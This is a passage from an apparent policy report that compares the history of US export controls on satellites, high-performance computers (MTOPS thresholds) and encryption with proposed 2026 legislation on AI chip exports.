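People who blamed the 1999 law for the industry's decline usually pointed to market share. The Air Force Research Laboratory published three series, and each defines the market differently:

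| What the series counts | Before | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American share of world revenue from making satellites, commercial and government | 63% (1996–98) | 52% | 42% |
| American share of commercial communications satellites launched, all orbits | 84% (1994–98) | 79% | 65% |
| The same, geostationary satellites only | 72% (1994–98) | 66% | 62% |

Geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, are large and expensive. The laboratory considered them the better guide to competitiveness.

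All three series fall, by 21, 19 and 10 percentage points. The laboratory's summary describes the last two as 20 per cent and 10 per cent decreases in manufacturing share, but both series count launches and the falls are in percentage points. The size of the effect depends on which series is quoted, with the revenue series showing the largest fall and the geostationary series the smallest. The American share of the whole space business, including services and ground equipment, was still about 60 per cent.

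The first column is a weak baseline because the State Department, not Commerce, had licensed much of the geostationary market in the period when American companies held 72 per cent of it. State still licensed commercial communications satellites in 1994 and 1995, and a satellite takes several years to go from order to launch, so many of those launched between 1996 and 1998 had been ordered under State's rules.

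The timing also complicates the explanation that the law caused the fall. Based on the yearly revenues behind the first series, the American share was about 63 per cent in 1999, 52 per cent in 2000 and 40 per cent in 2001, and then averaged 42 per cent for five years. Most of the drop had happened by 2001, when some of the satellites bringing in revenue still dated from before the law. If the law had been steadily driving customers away, the share should have kept falling.

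### Satellites without American parts

The law's clearest effect was that European companies chose to build "ITAR-free" satellites. These contain nothing on the Munitions List, so their owners can sell, move or launch them without the State Department's permission. The companies advertised this status, and some governments began to require it in their calls for bids. More than a third of the companies in the 2007 survey said that ITAR-free products had affected them.

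After spending a year studying the effect of the American rules, the European Space Agency had the SED-26 star tracker redesigned with French components in place of American ones. A star tracker is a camera that uses the positions of the stars to work out which way a satellite is pointing. An American supplier could lose such business even though the State Department would almost certainly have approved the sale. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licences for satellite parts going to 36 friendly countries. It approved 95.7 per cent without conditions, and 0.3 per cent, about six licences, were denied or returned for lack of information.

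The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* describes a satellite with no American components that the Paris-based operator Eutelsat was due to launch on a Chinese Long March rocket in 2010, at a price perhaps 40 per cent below Western bids. Eutelsat's W3C flew on a Long March 3B in October 2011. Congress had succeeded in its narrow aim of keeping American technology away from Chinese rockets, but China still won the customer, and American monitors had no right to attend. The Departments of Defense and State also warned that when foreign companies stop buying American parts, the United States loses a way of seeing what other countries are building.

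European governments might have paid for their own components anyway. Chao's group thought the controls had driven away countries that were at first happy to buy American parts. Young cited India's space programme as another example, though he accepted that foreign capabilities would eventually have grown without the controls.

### Other reasons for the decline

The telephone and internet companies that ordered satellites in the late 1990s went through a boom and then a bust. World revenue from making satellites fell from $12.4 billion in 1998 to $7.8 billion in 2005. A smaller market alone would not have reduced the American share, but the mix of satellites also changed. American companies had built most of the fleets of small satellites that Iridium and Globalstar put into low orbit in the late 1990s. Once those fleets were complete, the American share would have dropped under any export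 rules. This probably explains why the American share fell almost twice as far for all orbits as for geostationary satellites.

European competitors were also improving, and introduced three new satellite platforms between 2002 and 2006, while American companies had introduced none since 1999. European governments invested directly in their commercial satellite makers, and American companies complained of "buy European" policies. Even so, when BIS asked about barriers to foreign markets, export controls made up 58 per cent of the answers and preferences for local suppliers 16 per cent.

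For comparison, American rocket companies' share of the international commercial launch market fell from 40 per cent in 1996–2000 to 20 per cent in 2002–2006, which the laboratory attributed mainly to price. An American space business could evidently lose market share quickly for ordinary commercial reasons.

Exchange rates may have contributed. A euro was worth about $1.17 when it was introduced in January 1999, around $0.90 in 2000 and 2001, and more than $1.20 by 2004. European satellites were therefore cheap in dollars when many buyers were placing orders for launches in 2002 to 2004. The euro's later rise should have helped American makers, but most satellites ordered then would have launched after the series ends. The effect of exchange rates can't be separated from that of licensing using the laboratory's averages.

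Congress caused some of the delay at the State Department by sending satellites there. But the wait for a technical assistance agreement doubled between 2003 and 2006, while section 1513 stayed the same. More applications and too few staff are more likely causes of that increase, and the laboratory recommended matching staff to the workload. Other exporters also waited longer. The median time for a State Department export licence rose from 13 days in 2002 to 26 in 2006, and the backlog exceeded 10,000 cases, according to Government Accountability Office figures in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Impacts of U.S. Export Control Policies on Science and Technology Activities* (2009). A better-funded office could have reduced the harm without a change in the law.

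There is good evidence that the listing reduced American companies' sales, especially those of small suppliers, but only weak evidence that it caused most of the fall in market share. In the geostationary series, the loss up to 2006 was at most about ten percentage points, and the other causes account for part of that.

### The security case in 2012

Supporters of the 1999 law could argue that some harm to industry was justified to keep military technology from China. The 2012 official review by the Departments of Defense and State partly supports them. The departments warned that even ordinary commercial satellites could give a country with little experience in space its first military communications, imaging and jamming capabilities. They also warned that removing these satellites from the Munitions List without adequate Commerce controls could significantly improve another country's military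 potential. They described China as actively targeting American space technology.

The departments' proposed replacement was therefore stricter towards China than the ordinary Commerce rules. Officials would presume that licences should be denied for any country under an American arms embargo, and the 25 per cent allowance for American parts would not apply. A European satellite with one specially designed American connector would still need a licence to go to China, which officials would normally refuse. The departments also wanted to keep monitors at foreign launches, with more freedom to send them where the risk was highest.

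Chao's group acknowledged that the 1999 controls may have slowed other countries or raised their costs. After the review, the departments still supported strict limits on China, but they found no similar benefit in treating Canada or France as a risk, or in controlling satellites that any buyer could get from another country.

### From listing to repair

Members of Congress tried to undo the transfer almost at once. Bills in 2000 and 2001 would have returned communications satellites to Commerce, and a later one would have let companies send marketing information to close allies without a licence. All three failed. In the 2007–2008 Congress, the House passed a provision that would only have required a study of space export controls, but it did not become law either.

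The breakthrough came in the annual defence act, which had also contained the original law. Section 1248 of the act for fiscal 2010 ordered the Departments of Defense and State to assess the risks of taking satellites off the Munitions List. They sent an interim report in May 2011 and the final one in spring 2012, with draft rules attached. They could not issue those rules because only Congress could restore the president's power to do so.

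Congress returned the listing decision to the president in section 1261 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2013. The House passed the act by 315 votes to 107 and the Senate by 81 to 14, according to PolitiFact's *At last moment, Senate, House approve bill changing regulations*. Barack Obama signed it on 2 January 2013, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Law Clears Way for Satellites to be Removed from U.S. Munitions List*. The conditions included notice to Congress and a continuing ban on exports to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism, SpaceNews reported. The ban was the part of the 1999 policy with the strongest security case.

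The executive then took sixteen months to write the rules. On 13 May 2014 the State Department (2014) narrowed the satellite category of the Munitions List, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2014) moved the removed items to Commerce Department control. The change took effect 45 days later for some radiation-resistant microchips and on 10 November 2014 for most other items.

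The listing lasted fifteen years and eight months. Congress took almost fourteen years to let the president end it, and the agencies took nearly two more to write the rules. Congress had taken only about two years to overturn Clinton's 1996 transfer.

The rules still changed slowly after the decision returned to the executive. Officials began another review of space export controls in 2019, let it stall, revived it in 2023 and published drafts in 2024. *(Still) Awaiting Launch* (CSIS, 2026), by former White House space official Sean Wilson, reports that they had still not finished in September 2026 and that foreign companies were still selling ITAR-free products. A White House order of August 2026 gives the departments until 18 December to update the rules.

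The satellite case alone is not enough to separate the damage caused by Congress making the decision from the damage caused by the way it wrote section 1513. A technical threshold, an exception for allies or an expiry date would each have prevented some of the damage, and Congress could have included any of them in 1998.

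## Computer speed limits written into law in the late 1990s

In November 1997, Congress set a speed threshold for computer exports in the defence act for fiscal 1998. Anyone sending a faster computer to any of about 50 countries, including China and Russia, had to notify the government first. The president could raise the threshold, but the change could not take effect for six months. Eleven months after passing the act, Congress moved satellites to the Munitions List without setting a technical threshold. The 1997 law is the closest precedent for the chip thresholds in the 2026 bills.

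### A measure of speed and four groups of countries

The limits were set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like total processing performance, MTOPS is a maximum calculated from a computer's design rather than measured on real work. Adding processors raised the score less than proportionally. A 1999 Intel Pentium III chip scored 1,710, and a computer with two of them scored 3,177.

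The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), a rule from the office now called BIS, sorted the world into four tiers:

- Tier 1, including Western Europe, Japan and Canada, needed no licence at any speed.
- Tier 2, including South America, South Korea and Poland, needed one above 10,000 MTOPS.
- Tier 3, including China, Russia, India and Israel, needed one above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and above 2,000 for military ones.
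- Tier 4, including Iran and North Korea, could buy essentially nothing.

The bureau expected 7,000 MTOPS computers to be widely available within two years, and it wanted limits that would last 18 to 24 months.

Exporters to Tier 3 countries had to judge whether a buyer was civilian. In September 1998, *Export Controls*, a report by GAO (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the executive branch for Congress, noted that this was difficult in China. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2003) describes a Sun computer that a Hong Kong distributor sold without a licence to a Chinese military research institute, and 16 IBM machines that reached a Russian nuclear weapons site. It presents the 1997 law as partly a response to the Cox committee, but the House did not create that committee until June 1998.

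### What the law required

Sections 1211 to 1215, which the legal publisher Counsel Stack reproduces as later amended, required exporters to notify Commerce before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. Commerce had 24 hours to pass the notice to the Defense, Energy and State departments and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and they had ten days to object in writing. The sale could go ahead without a licence unless one of them objected. After delivery, Commerce had to check every such computer and report the results to Congress each year.

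The president could change the 2,000 figure by sending a report to two committees in each chamber. The report had to cover whether other countries sold computers of the new speed, every militarily significant use for them, and how those uses would affect American security. The committees had no vote, and the new figure took effect after 180 days, which Congress cut to 60 in October 2000. The president had to give 120 days' notice before taking a country off the list and could not legally remove some countries at all, in practice China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel.

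The law set only the computer speed at which notice and inspection requirements began. Commerce kept the licence limits in its own rules and could raise them immediately. The law's waiting period applied to any new notice level, so a president would have had to wait even to lower it.

Officials complained about the workload, and the national security adviser, Sandy Berger, warned of a "bureaucratic logjam", though a Commerce official had testified that only about two exports a week would need notice, according to the Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*. A logjam became more plausible as ordinary computers got faster. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reported that the government approved 4,092 computers and upgrades above 2,000 MTOPS for Tier 3 between November 1997 and August 1999, or about 44 a week. Only 141, or 3.4 per cent, had gone through licensing because the buyer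 or use might be sensitive. By January 2002 Commerce had about 700 inspections outstanding in China, where the government set the schedule.

### How long each limit lasted

The table gives the speed above which a civilian buyer in China or another Tier 3 country needed a licence. Processor speeds are manufacturers' or official estimates.

| From | Licence limit (MTOPS) | Lasted | Processors at the time (MTOPS) |
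|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 42 months | Desktop chips well under 1,700 |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | 6 months | Pentium III 1,710; AMD Athlon 2,130; Apple G4 2,469 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 7 months | Fastest mass-market chip 3,000–4,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 4 months | New chip of 6,100 expected that autumn |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 14 months | Most new desktops 2,000–6,000 |
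| March 2002 | 190,000 | About 4 years | Intel Itanium, a server chip, 6,500 |

The limits stayed well above the speed of a single desktop chip because officials based them on larger machines with four, eight or 32 processors.

The notice level, which the statute did control, rose more slowly than the licence limit. It stayed at 2,000 for 26 months, then at 6,500 for almost seven months and at 12,500 for just over six. Commerce raised the licence limit to 20,000 in February 2000, but the notice level stayed at 6,500 until mid-August, so for about six months it was less than a third of the limit.

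Yet the 7,000 licence limit, which the executive could have raised at any time, lasted 16 months longer than the 2,000 notice level. Officials had designed the licence limit to last at most two years but kept it for three and a half. In July 1999 the administration promised to review the limits every six months, a promise repeated in the Federal Register (2000), and increases then came quickly.

### Apple's "banned" supercomputer

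Apple launched the Power Mac G4 on 31 August 1999. Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40* quotes Steve Jobs as saying that the government had classified the computer as a supercomputer and prohibited its export to over 50 nations. Apple ran an advertisement about this, and Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* still describes the computer as "classed as a weapon".

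The rules in force that day were milder. The 400 MHz model scored 2,469 MTOPS and the 450 MHz model 2,775, according to TechJunkie. Four weeks earlier, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) had raised the licence limit for civilian sales to Tier 3 countries, which included China, to 12,300 MTOPS. Apple could therefore sell a G4 to a civilian in China without a licence if it gave notice and no agency objected within ten days. It still needed a licence to sell to military buyers there, and no American computer could be exported to Tier 4 countries. The G4 was never legally a weapon, because the Commerce Department controlled its export, not the State Department.

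For a product sold in shops, however, the notice rule worked much like a ban. The exporter had to supply the information required for a licence application, including who would use the machine, and Commerce then had to inspect it. An Associated Press article quoted in MacRumors' *Apple's Super Computer* (2000) reported that Apple could not market the G4 in more than 50 countries until the rules changed in January. AMD's Athlon also exceeded the speed limit.

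The statute caused this delay. The White House had announced on 1 July, two months before the launch, that the notice level would rise to 6,500, and Congress received the president's report on 26 July. Because of the 180-day wait, the new level took effect on 23 January 2000, when the G4 had been on the market for 145 days. Under the later 60-day wait, the gap would have been 24 days.

The executive could also have cleared the G4 before its launch by sending a report no later than early March 1999. President Clinton did not send a report until 20 months after the law passed, although officials had predicted in the 1996 rule that its limits would soon be out of date.

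### GAO's reviews of the president's reasons

GAO reviewed the reports that presidents sent Congress to justify higher limits, and found them inadequate in 1999, 2000 and 2002.

The July 1999 report discussed how important a strong computer industry was to the country but left out the effect on national security. It called some computers "widely available" and therefore uncontrollable, but neither the law nor the report defined those terms. It based the 12,300 limit on eight-processor machines, which had only just come on sale. The foreign suppliers it cited were German and Japanese companies, whose governments had their own export controls.

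The president's report on raising the limit to 28,000 covered 22 military uses. A study sponsored by the Defense and Commerce departments listed 172 such uses at speeds up to that limit, including 47 between the old limit and the new one, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). The responsible Defense agency told GAO that it lacked the resources to do its own review.

The increase to 190,000 MTOPS had the weakest documented support. An industry coalition had requested it in a letter, and the president's report predicted that ten named companies would sell 32-processor Itanium computers of about that speed in early 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that one of them, Unisys, was making such a machine in May. Commerce had not checked the forecast with a formal study of foreign supply. Little trade was at stake, since exporters applied for only 16 licences at or above 85,000 MTOPS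 in 2001 and received 15.

Commerce replied that it had thoroughly reviewed the limits with the other departments. The State Department acknowledged gaps in the report but maintained that no one could effectively control such computers any longer. GAO found that officials did not know whether raising the limits would damage American security, but it did not show that any of the increases had done so.

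This record is evidence against blaming Congress alone for the rigid limits of the 1990s. The law let the president choose any speed if he justified it in a report, and officials mostly based their choice on what the industry would sell next. The law set no penalty for a poorly reasoned report, so each new limit took effect on schedule, and Congress could have stopped one only by passing another law. The waiting period gave members of Congress time and information, but the only change they made to it was to shorten it.

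### Clusters and the end of MTOPS

GAO criticised the limits as well as the reasons for raising them. In its 2000 review, it called the control system ineffective because buyers could link ordinary computers into a cluster. The machines in a cluster each work on part of a problem at the same time and exchange results over a network. People had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new 28,000 limit, from readily available components that were each too slow to need a licence. One such cluster was at a research centre in India, a Tier 3 country.

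Twenty chips rated at 3,500 MTOPS each have a combined theoretical speed of 70,000 MTOPS. A real cluster is slower because the machines spend time dividing up work and waiting for one another. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that clusters performed at most a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers, but linking the machines added only 10 to 30 per cent to their cost.

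Clusters were also hard to run without the seller's software, and they were poorly suited to problems that don't divide well or need fast answers. In 2002 GAO cited these drawbacks, and a Defense Department analysis that found clusters inferior to single large machines, to argue against lifting the limit so fast. That argument is hard to reconcile with GAO's conclusion in 2000. Most likely, the limits still slowed some military work but could no longer keep a given amount of computing power out of China.

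The unit was also flawed because it depended mainly on a processor's clock speed and ignored how quickly memory could supply data. Experts meeting in 1997 had found that actual performance could differ from the score by a factor of two. GAO collected a dozen ideas for improvement, including tying the limit to a published list of the world's 500 fastest computers or to whichever chips were in mass production. Either would have kept the limit up to date without a new decision each time, but the limit would have followed the market rather than military danger.

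In 2002 the Commerce secretary, Donald Evans, told GAO that only a change in the statute could replace MTOPS. The Senate had voted 85 to 14 in September 2001 for a bill that would have repealed the computer provisions, but it did not become law. BIS replaced MTOPS anyway in April 2006 with a measure called Adjusted Peak Performance. It takes the number of 64-bit calculations each processor can do per second, multiplies it by 0.9 for vector processors, which specialise in long lists of numbers, or by 0.3 for all others, and adds up the results. A chip that does 12 billion calculations a second scores 10.8 billion if it is a vector processor and 3.6 billion if it is not. The formula therefore makes it easier to export ordinary hardware, which is less suited to work such as simulating nuclear weapons.

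Congress has not amended section 1211 since 2000, and its text still refers to MTOPS. That wording was evidently less of an obstacle than Evans had suggested. The section's reporting requirement was still in force in June 2017, eleven years after the switch from MTOPS, when Donald Trump delegated the president's duty to report on new levels to the Commerce secretary.

### How far the comparison with AI chips holds

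Numerical limits go out of date as badly now as they did then. An H200 does about 990 million MTOPS, more than 5,000 times the 2002 limit, counting only operations and not adjusting for the shorter numbers it works on. Like MTOPS, total processing performance leaves out memory speed, though BIS now limits that separately.

Clustering is a greater threat to AI chip controls than it was to the 1990s computer limits in one respect, because AI training divides well across many chips. Companies already train models on thousands of linked chips, so a buyer of weaker chips loses less than a 1990s weapons laboratory did. However, the parts are harder to get. Cluster builders in 2000 could buy unlicensed processors that factories made by the million, whereas few companies can make a competitive AI chip, and the rules also cover some chips below the main threshold. A Chinese buyer can still cluster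 whatever chips the rules allow or Chinese factories produce, but has to pay for more chips and more electricity.

Data-centre chips also go mostly to companies that buy in bulk, so a notice rule would be far easier to follow for them than it was for desktop computers. The two cases are less alike commercially. Tier 3 countries bought only 6 per cent of America's high-performance computer exports between January 1996 and September 1997, which limited what the 1997 law could cost the industry.

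The 1997 law is a better guide to waiting periods than to outright bans. It let the president raise the speed limit after a delay, and presidents did so repeatedly. If a statute banned licences above a fixed speed and gave the president no such power, Congress would have to make each change itself.

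## The encryption fights of the 1990s

Congress set no threshold for encryption exports in the 1990s. Executive officials chose the limit and could have changed it at any time, without the 180-day wait that applied to computers. They still kept the main limit for about four years and took more than seven years to abandon such limits.

### Keys of 40, 56 and 128 bits

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a string of binary digits, or bits, can read it. If the method has no flaw, an eavesdropper has to try keys one after another, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key has 2^56, about 72 quadrillion, or 65,536 times as many. A 128-bit key has 2^128, about 3.4 × 10^38.

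The government's Data Encryption Standard (DES), adopted in 1977, used 56-bit keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, showed how weak those keys had become. For less than $250,000, it built a machine that connected a personal computer to a large array of custom chips. The machine tried 88 billion keys a second and found a 56-bit key in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the possibilities. At that speed it could try every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds, every 56-bit key in nine and a half days, and every 128-bit key in about 10^20 years. Six months later the machine and a worldwide team of helpers found another 56-bit key in under 23 hours, according to EFF (1999).

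### From munition to retail product

For decades after the Second World War, governments and armed forces bought nearly all encryption equipment, and the State Department kept every kind on the Munitions List. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) is the main source for this history. Diffie and Landau both opposed the controls and worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company, and Whitfield Diffie had helped invent the cryptography that now protects internet commerce. They explain that munitions rules suited software badly because each licence had to name the customer, while software companies sold through resellers who might not know who the buyers were or want to identify them. The law also let officials refuse a sale even if the buyer could easily get the same thing elsewhere. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign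 communications, advised on the licences.

In 1992 officials and the software industry agreed on an easier export process. Programs using either of two approved encryption methods with 40-bit keys would move to the Commerce list after one review. To check a program, the State Department sent the company test data and a key, and the company had to return the correct encrypted result. The department published these conditions in a newsletter rather than the Federal Register, so it could change them without asking for public comment.

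Congress had asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study the policy. The resulting report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), found no analytical basis for the 40-bit figure and described it as probably a political compromise. In the summer of 1995, a French researcher found a 40-bit key in eight days using a network of about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found one in eight days using a single $83,000 computer.

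Meanwhile the Clinton administration tried to make strong encryption acceptable by ensuring that the government could still decrypt it. AT&T had announced a telephone that encrypted calls with DES, which would have obstructed wiretaps. In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which used a secret 80-bit encryption algorithm. Federal agencies would hold a copy of each chip's key, split into parts, and police with legal authority could obtain it. Officials adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard in February 1994, although the National Research Council recorded that virtually every written comment opposed it. AT&T put the chip in its telephone, but few other companies wanted it.

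On 15 November 1996 Clinton moved civilian encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce list. His *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Encryption Products Export Controls* (1996) explains that he relied on emergency powers because the ordinary dual-use statute had lapsed. The move changed less than it seemed to. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years only if they promised to develop "key recovery", a new name for the Clipper idea that someone other than the user should be able to produce the key. Clinton's order also waived the usual Commerce requirement that officials consider whether foreign buyers can get an equivalent product elsewhere. The State Department staff who had handled encryption moved to Commerce with it, and the Justice Department joined the reviews.

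In September 1998, two months after EFF's test, the administration dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products. By then customers wanted 128-bit encryption. Vice President Al Gore announced on 16 September 1999 that key length would largely stop mattering for exports, and the Commerce Department issued the new rules 120 days later.

| From | Key length that ordinary commercial software could have | Main condition |
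|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 40 bits | An approved method and one review |
| January 1997 | 56 bits | A promise to develop key recovery |
| September 1998 | 56 bits | One review |
| January 2000 | Any | One review; a licence for some sales to governments |

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies sell encryption of any strength to private customers in every country except seven that Washington listed as supporting terrorism. A company could start shipping 30 days after it submitted a complete request for review, unless officials told it otherwise. Companies could also sell "retail" products, roughly those that sell widely without much customising or support, to foreign governments, but they still needed a licence to sell them other encryption products. The retail category excluded equipment for protecting large communications networks, the NSA's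 main targets. Commerce put the rule into effect the day it was published and took comments afterwards.

### Bills that never became law

Members of Congress tried to loosen the controls from 1993 onwards. Maria Cantwell, a House Democrat whose district included many software workers, introduced a bill in November 1993 to give Commerce control of non-military encryption software. It had four cosponsors by the following February. Her proposal went into a larger export bill, but the House Intelligence Committee took it out, and she planned to offer it again as an amendment. On 20 July 1994, Gore (1994) wrote to her that the administration disagreed with her about how much the controls were hurting industry but shared her wish for a comprehensive policy. She dropped the amendment the next day. VTW's *HR 3937 now a dead end; House Rules Comm results* (1994) described the deal as a retreat by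 Gore on the Clipper chip. But Cantwell had given up her bill for a promise, and the 40-bit limit stayed in place for more than two years afterwards.

In 1996 Senator Conrad Burns, a Republican, sponsored the Pro-CODE bill to free exports of widely sold encryption software, and his subcommittee held hearings on it that June, according to Tech Monitor. In 1997 the Senate Commerce Committee set aside a new version of the bill and approved a rival one that promoted key recovery.

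The longest campaign was for the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) bill, which the Republican Bob Goodlatte introduced in three successive Congresses. ProPublica lists 46 cosponsors for the 1996 version (*H.R.3011*) and 258 for the 1997 version. Goodlatte (1998) told the House in *The Security and Freedom Through Encryption Act* that the bill's supporters ranged from the US Chamber of Commerce to the American Civil Liberties Union and the National Rifle Association. He introduced the third version in February 1999 with 204 colleagues, including the Republican majority leader and whip.

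A bill with 258 cosponsors has the support of a majority of the House, but not the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Diffie and Landau judge that none of the encryption bills came close to that margin. Congress was also divided. In 1997 the House Intelligence Committee approved a version of SAFE that would have required key recovery even in products sold in the United States. In 1999 the Armed Services and Intelligence committees again rewrote the bill, this time to keep the president in control of exports.

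Even so, SAFE probably influenced the September 1999 decision. By then, all five committees with jurisdiction had sent a version forward, and the bill was on the House calendar. Diffie and Landau argue that the administration gave way to keep control of the policy, because it could later rewrite its own regulation but not a statute. The timing fits their account, but there were other possible influences. Gore was running for president and needed support in Silicon Valley, where the controls were unpopular.

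The two episodes suggest that a bill without a veto-proof majority has more influence when it is close to a floor vote. Cantwell, who had four cosponsors and whose amendment a committee had already removed, obtained only a letter. Goodlatte's bill was ready for a vote in the full House, and within months companies could export almost any encryption product.

### Source code as speech

Programmers write source code in a language people can read, which a computer then translates into instructions it can run. Officials let printed source code leave the country freely but required a licence for the same code in electronic form. In 1994 they cleared a cryptography textbook for export but refused to clear a disk containing programs from the book. MIT Press tested the distinction by printing the source code of Pretty Good Privacy, a strong email encryption program, in a typeface that scanners could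 read easily. The government didn't challenge the book.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish his own encryption method online. He sued without applying for a licence, arguing that the licence requirement violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A federal district court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and in May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority objected mainly to officials' discretion. Anyone who wanted to publish needed permission first, the rules set no firm limits on when officials could refuse it, and courts could not review a refusal. Laws that require permission before speaking usually fail on these grounds.

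The full appeals court withdrew that opinion and agreed to rehear the case but never did. The January 2000 rules let anyone post free, publicly available source code after emailing the government a copy or a link, and the government then argued that the dispute was over. Diffie and Landau think officials were relieved, because they feared losing in the Supreme Court.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a website for his course on computers and the law. A district judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that source code is mostly functional rather than expressive. In April 2000 the federal appeals court for Ohio disagreed, holding in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that the government may regulate what code does if it has a substantial interest and restricts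 speech no more than necessary. It sent the case back for the lower court to consider the new export rules.

The lawsuits explain why the 2000 rules treated published source code as they did, but they explain little of the rest of the rules. Microsoft and Netscape sold finished programs and kept most of their source code secret, so even a complete victory for Bernstein would not have lifted the controls on their exports. Whether the same protection covers AI model weights is a separate dispute. The rulings show that courts will examine an export control more closely when it restricts publication, even though export controls are exempt from ordinary administrative law.

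### Lost sales and foreign suppliers

American software companies made about half their sales abroad. Selling a version with weak encryption abroad and a strong one at home meant paying twice for support and marketing, so many sold only the weak one. The downloadable version of Netscape's web browser used 40-bit keys, while the boxed American version used 128-bit keys. Most Americans downloaded the weaker version. The export controls therefore weakened security at home, where no law limited encryption. The FBI told the National Research Council that the controls may well have slowed the spread of encryption inside the United States.

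Companies also lost business because of delays. One company asked for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices. Its government contacts expected a quick approval, but it was still waiting more than a year later. Officials took two years to write a rule allowing Americans to travel with encryption on their laptops.

Nobody could measure the total loss. Estimates of the affected market ran from a few hundred million dollars a year to tens of billions, and the committee could not narrow that range. A software trade group had put the revenue at risk at $6 billion to $9 billion. The evidence of foreign competition was mixed in 1996. A security company had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, but Commerce and the NSA found no general-purpose foreign software that included encryption. The committee judged from brochures and manuals that many of the foreign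 products had poor security. One British program accepted keys a single character long. Foreign competition was therefore more a future risk than a current cause of lost sales.

In June 2000 the European Union ended controls on encryption exports among its members and to close partners. On 17 July the Clinton administration announced similar freedom for American companies selling to the EU and eight other countries, including their governments, and removed the 30-day wait. The Bureau of Export Administration put this into a rule that October. By then SAFE had stalled and Bernstein's case had lost its urgency, so foreign competition was probably enough by itself to persuade the executive branch to loosen controls, though it had less influence before a rival government acted.

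### The case for keeping the limits

The agencies had serious reasons to resist. The White House (1996) warned that encryption used by international criminal organisations could threaten Americans at home and abroad. The NSA's equipment had to select messages worth recording within a fraction of a second of intercepting them, which it did by scanning unencrypted text. The NSA could break any single message encrypted with a 40-bit key, but if even a few per cent of the world's traffic used such keys, sorting would become much harder. Officials also knew they would eventually lose access, and wanted to delay the loss.

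The National Research Council's committee, 13 of whose 16 members had security clearances, concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption abroad to some extent, because American products dominated the market and few foreign companies had filled the gap. But Americans rarely used encryption either, so the controls could not have been the only reason it was uncommon abroad. Major powers already had their own ciphers, which the controls did not affect. The committee accepted that looser rules would damage intelligence collection but still recommended them. It also proposed keeping some controls to give the agencies time to adapt.

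Key recovery suited police, who could take a court order to whoever held the key, but it did little for the NSA, which collected foreign messages in bulk and in secret. Diffie and Landau write that the intelligence agencies defended the administration's proposals less energetically as the proposals moved towards what police needed.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 were an early test of the decision. Diffie and Landau found no evidence that encryption had contributed to the failure to prevent them. Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls but dropped the idea after several weeks because neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress supported it. Encryption did hinder police later. In 2012 the federal courts' annual wiretap report first recorded cases in which investigators could not read encrypted messages. There were four, in a year when judges authorised about 3,400 wiretaps.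 In 2016 the FBI went to court to make Apple help it unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. The extent of the harm to intelligence gathering remains secret, so outsiders can judge the policing argument better than the NSA's.

The old limits also did damage after they ended. The 1992 conditions set a 512-bit limit on the keys that two computers use to agree on a secret. These keys must be much longer than other kinds to be equally strong, and 512 bits was weak. Programmers left support for 512-bit keys in web software for years. In 2015 researchers disclosed two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that tricked browsers and websites into using them.

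### Speed that officials did not use

The executive could act quickly. It replaced the whole system 120 days after deciding to, and responded to the European change within weeks, while Congress took almost fourteen years to give the president back the power to reclassify satellites. But from 1992 to 1996, while computers improved rapidly, officials made no significant change to the encryption rules, and the National Research Council complained that policy changed much more slowly than the products it governed. The agencies that benefited from the export limit helped decide how long it lasted, and the companies and users it hurt had no vote.

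The committee wanted Congress more involved for this reason. It called Congress the best place to weigh the competing interests in public, and thought explicit legislation would give companies more certainty. But the committee's technical forecast shows why writing a key-length limit into a statute would have been risky. It recommended making 56-bit DES easy to export and expected DES to be good enough for most purposes for another decade. EFF's machine broke it two years later. The committee had foreseen that the limit would need to be raised periodically, which is easier to do by regulation than by statute.

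The encryption fights are a limited guide to AI chip controls for two reasons. First, anyone could copy encryption software and send it abroad over a telephone line, whereas officials could control encryption hardware much as they control other arms. Chips are hardware, so the leaks under the encryption rules are weak evidence about whether chip controls can work. Second, most of the bills in the 1990s and the industry both pushed the executive to loosen its rules, so it could satisfy both with one regulation. In 2026 the chip bills would tighten the rules while Nvidia wants to keep selling, so a president who satisfied Congress would disappoint the industry. A chip bill that does not become law would therefore probably have less influence than SAFE did.

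## Export controls without a statute

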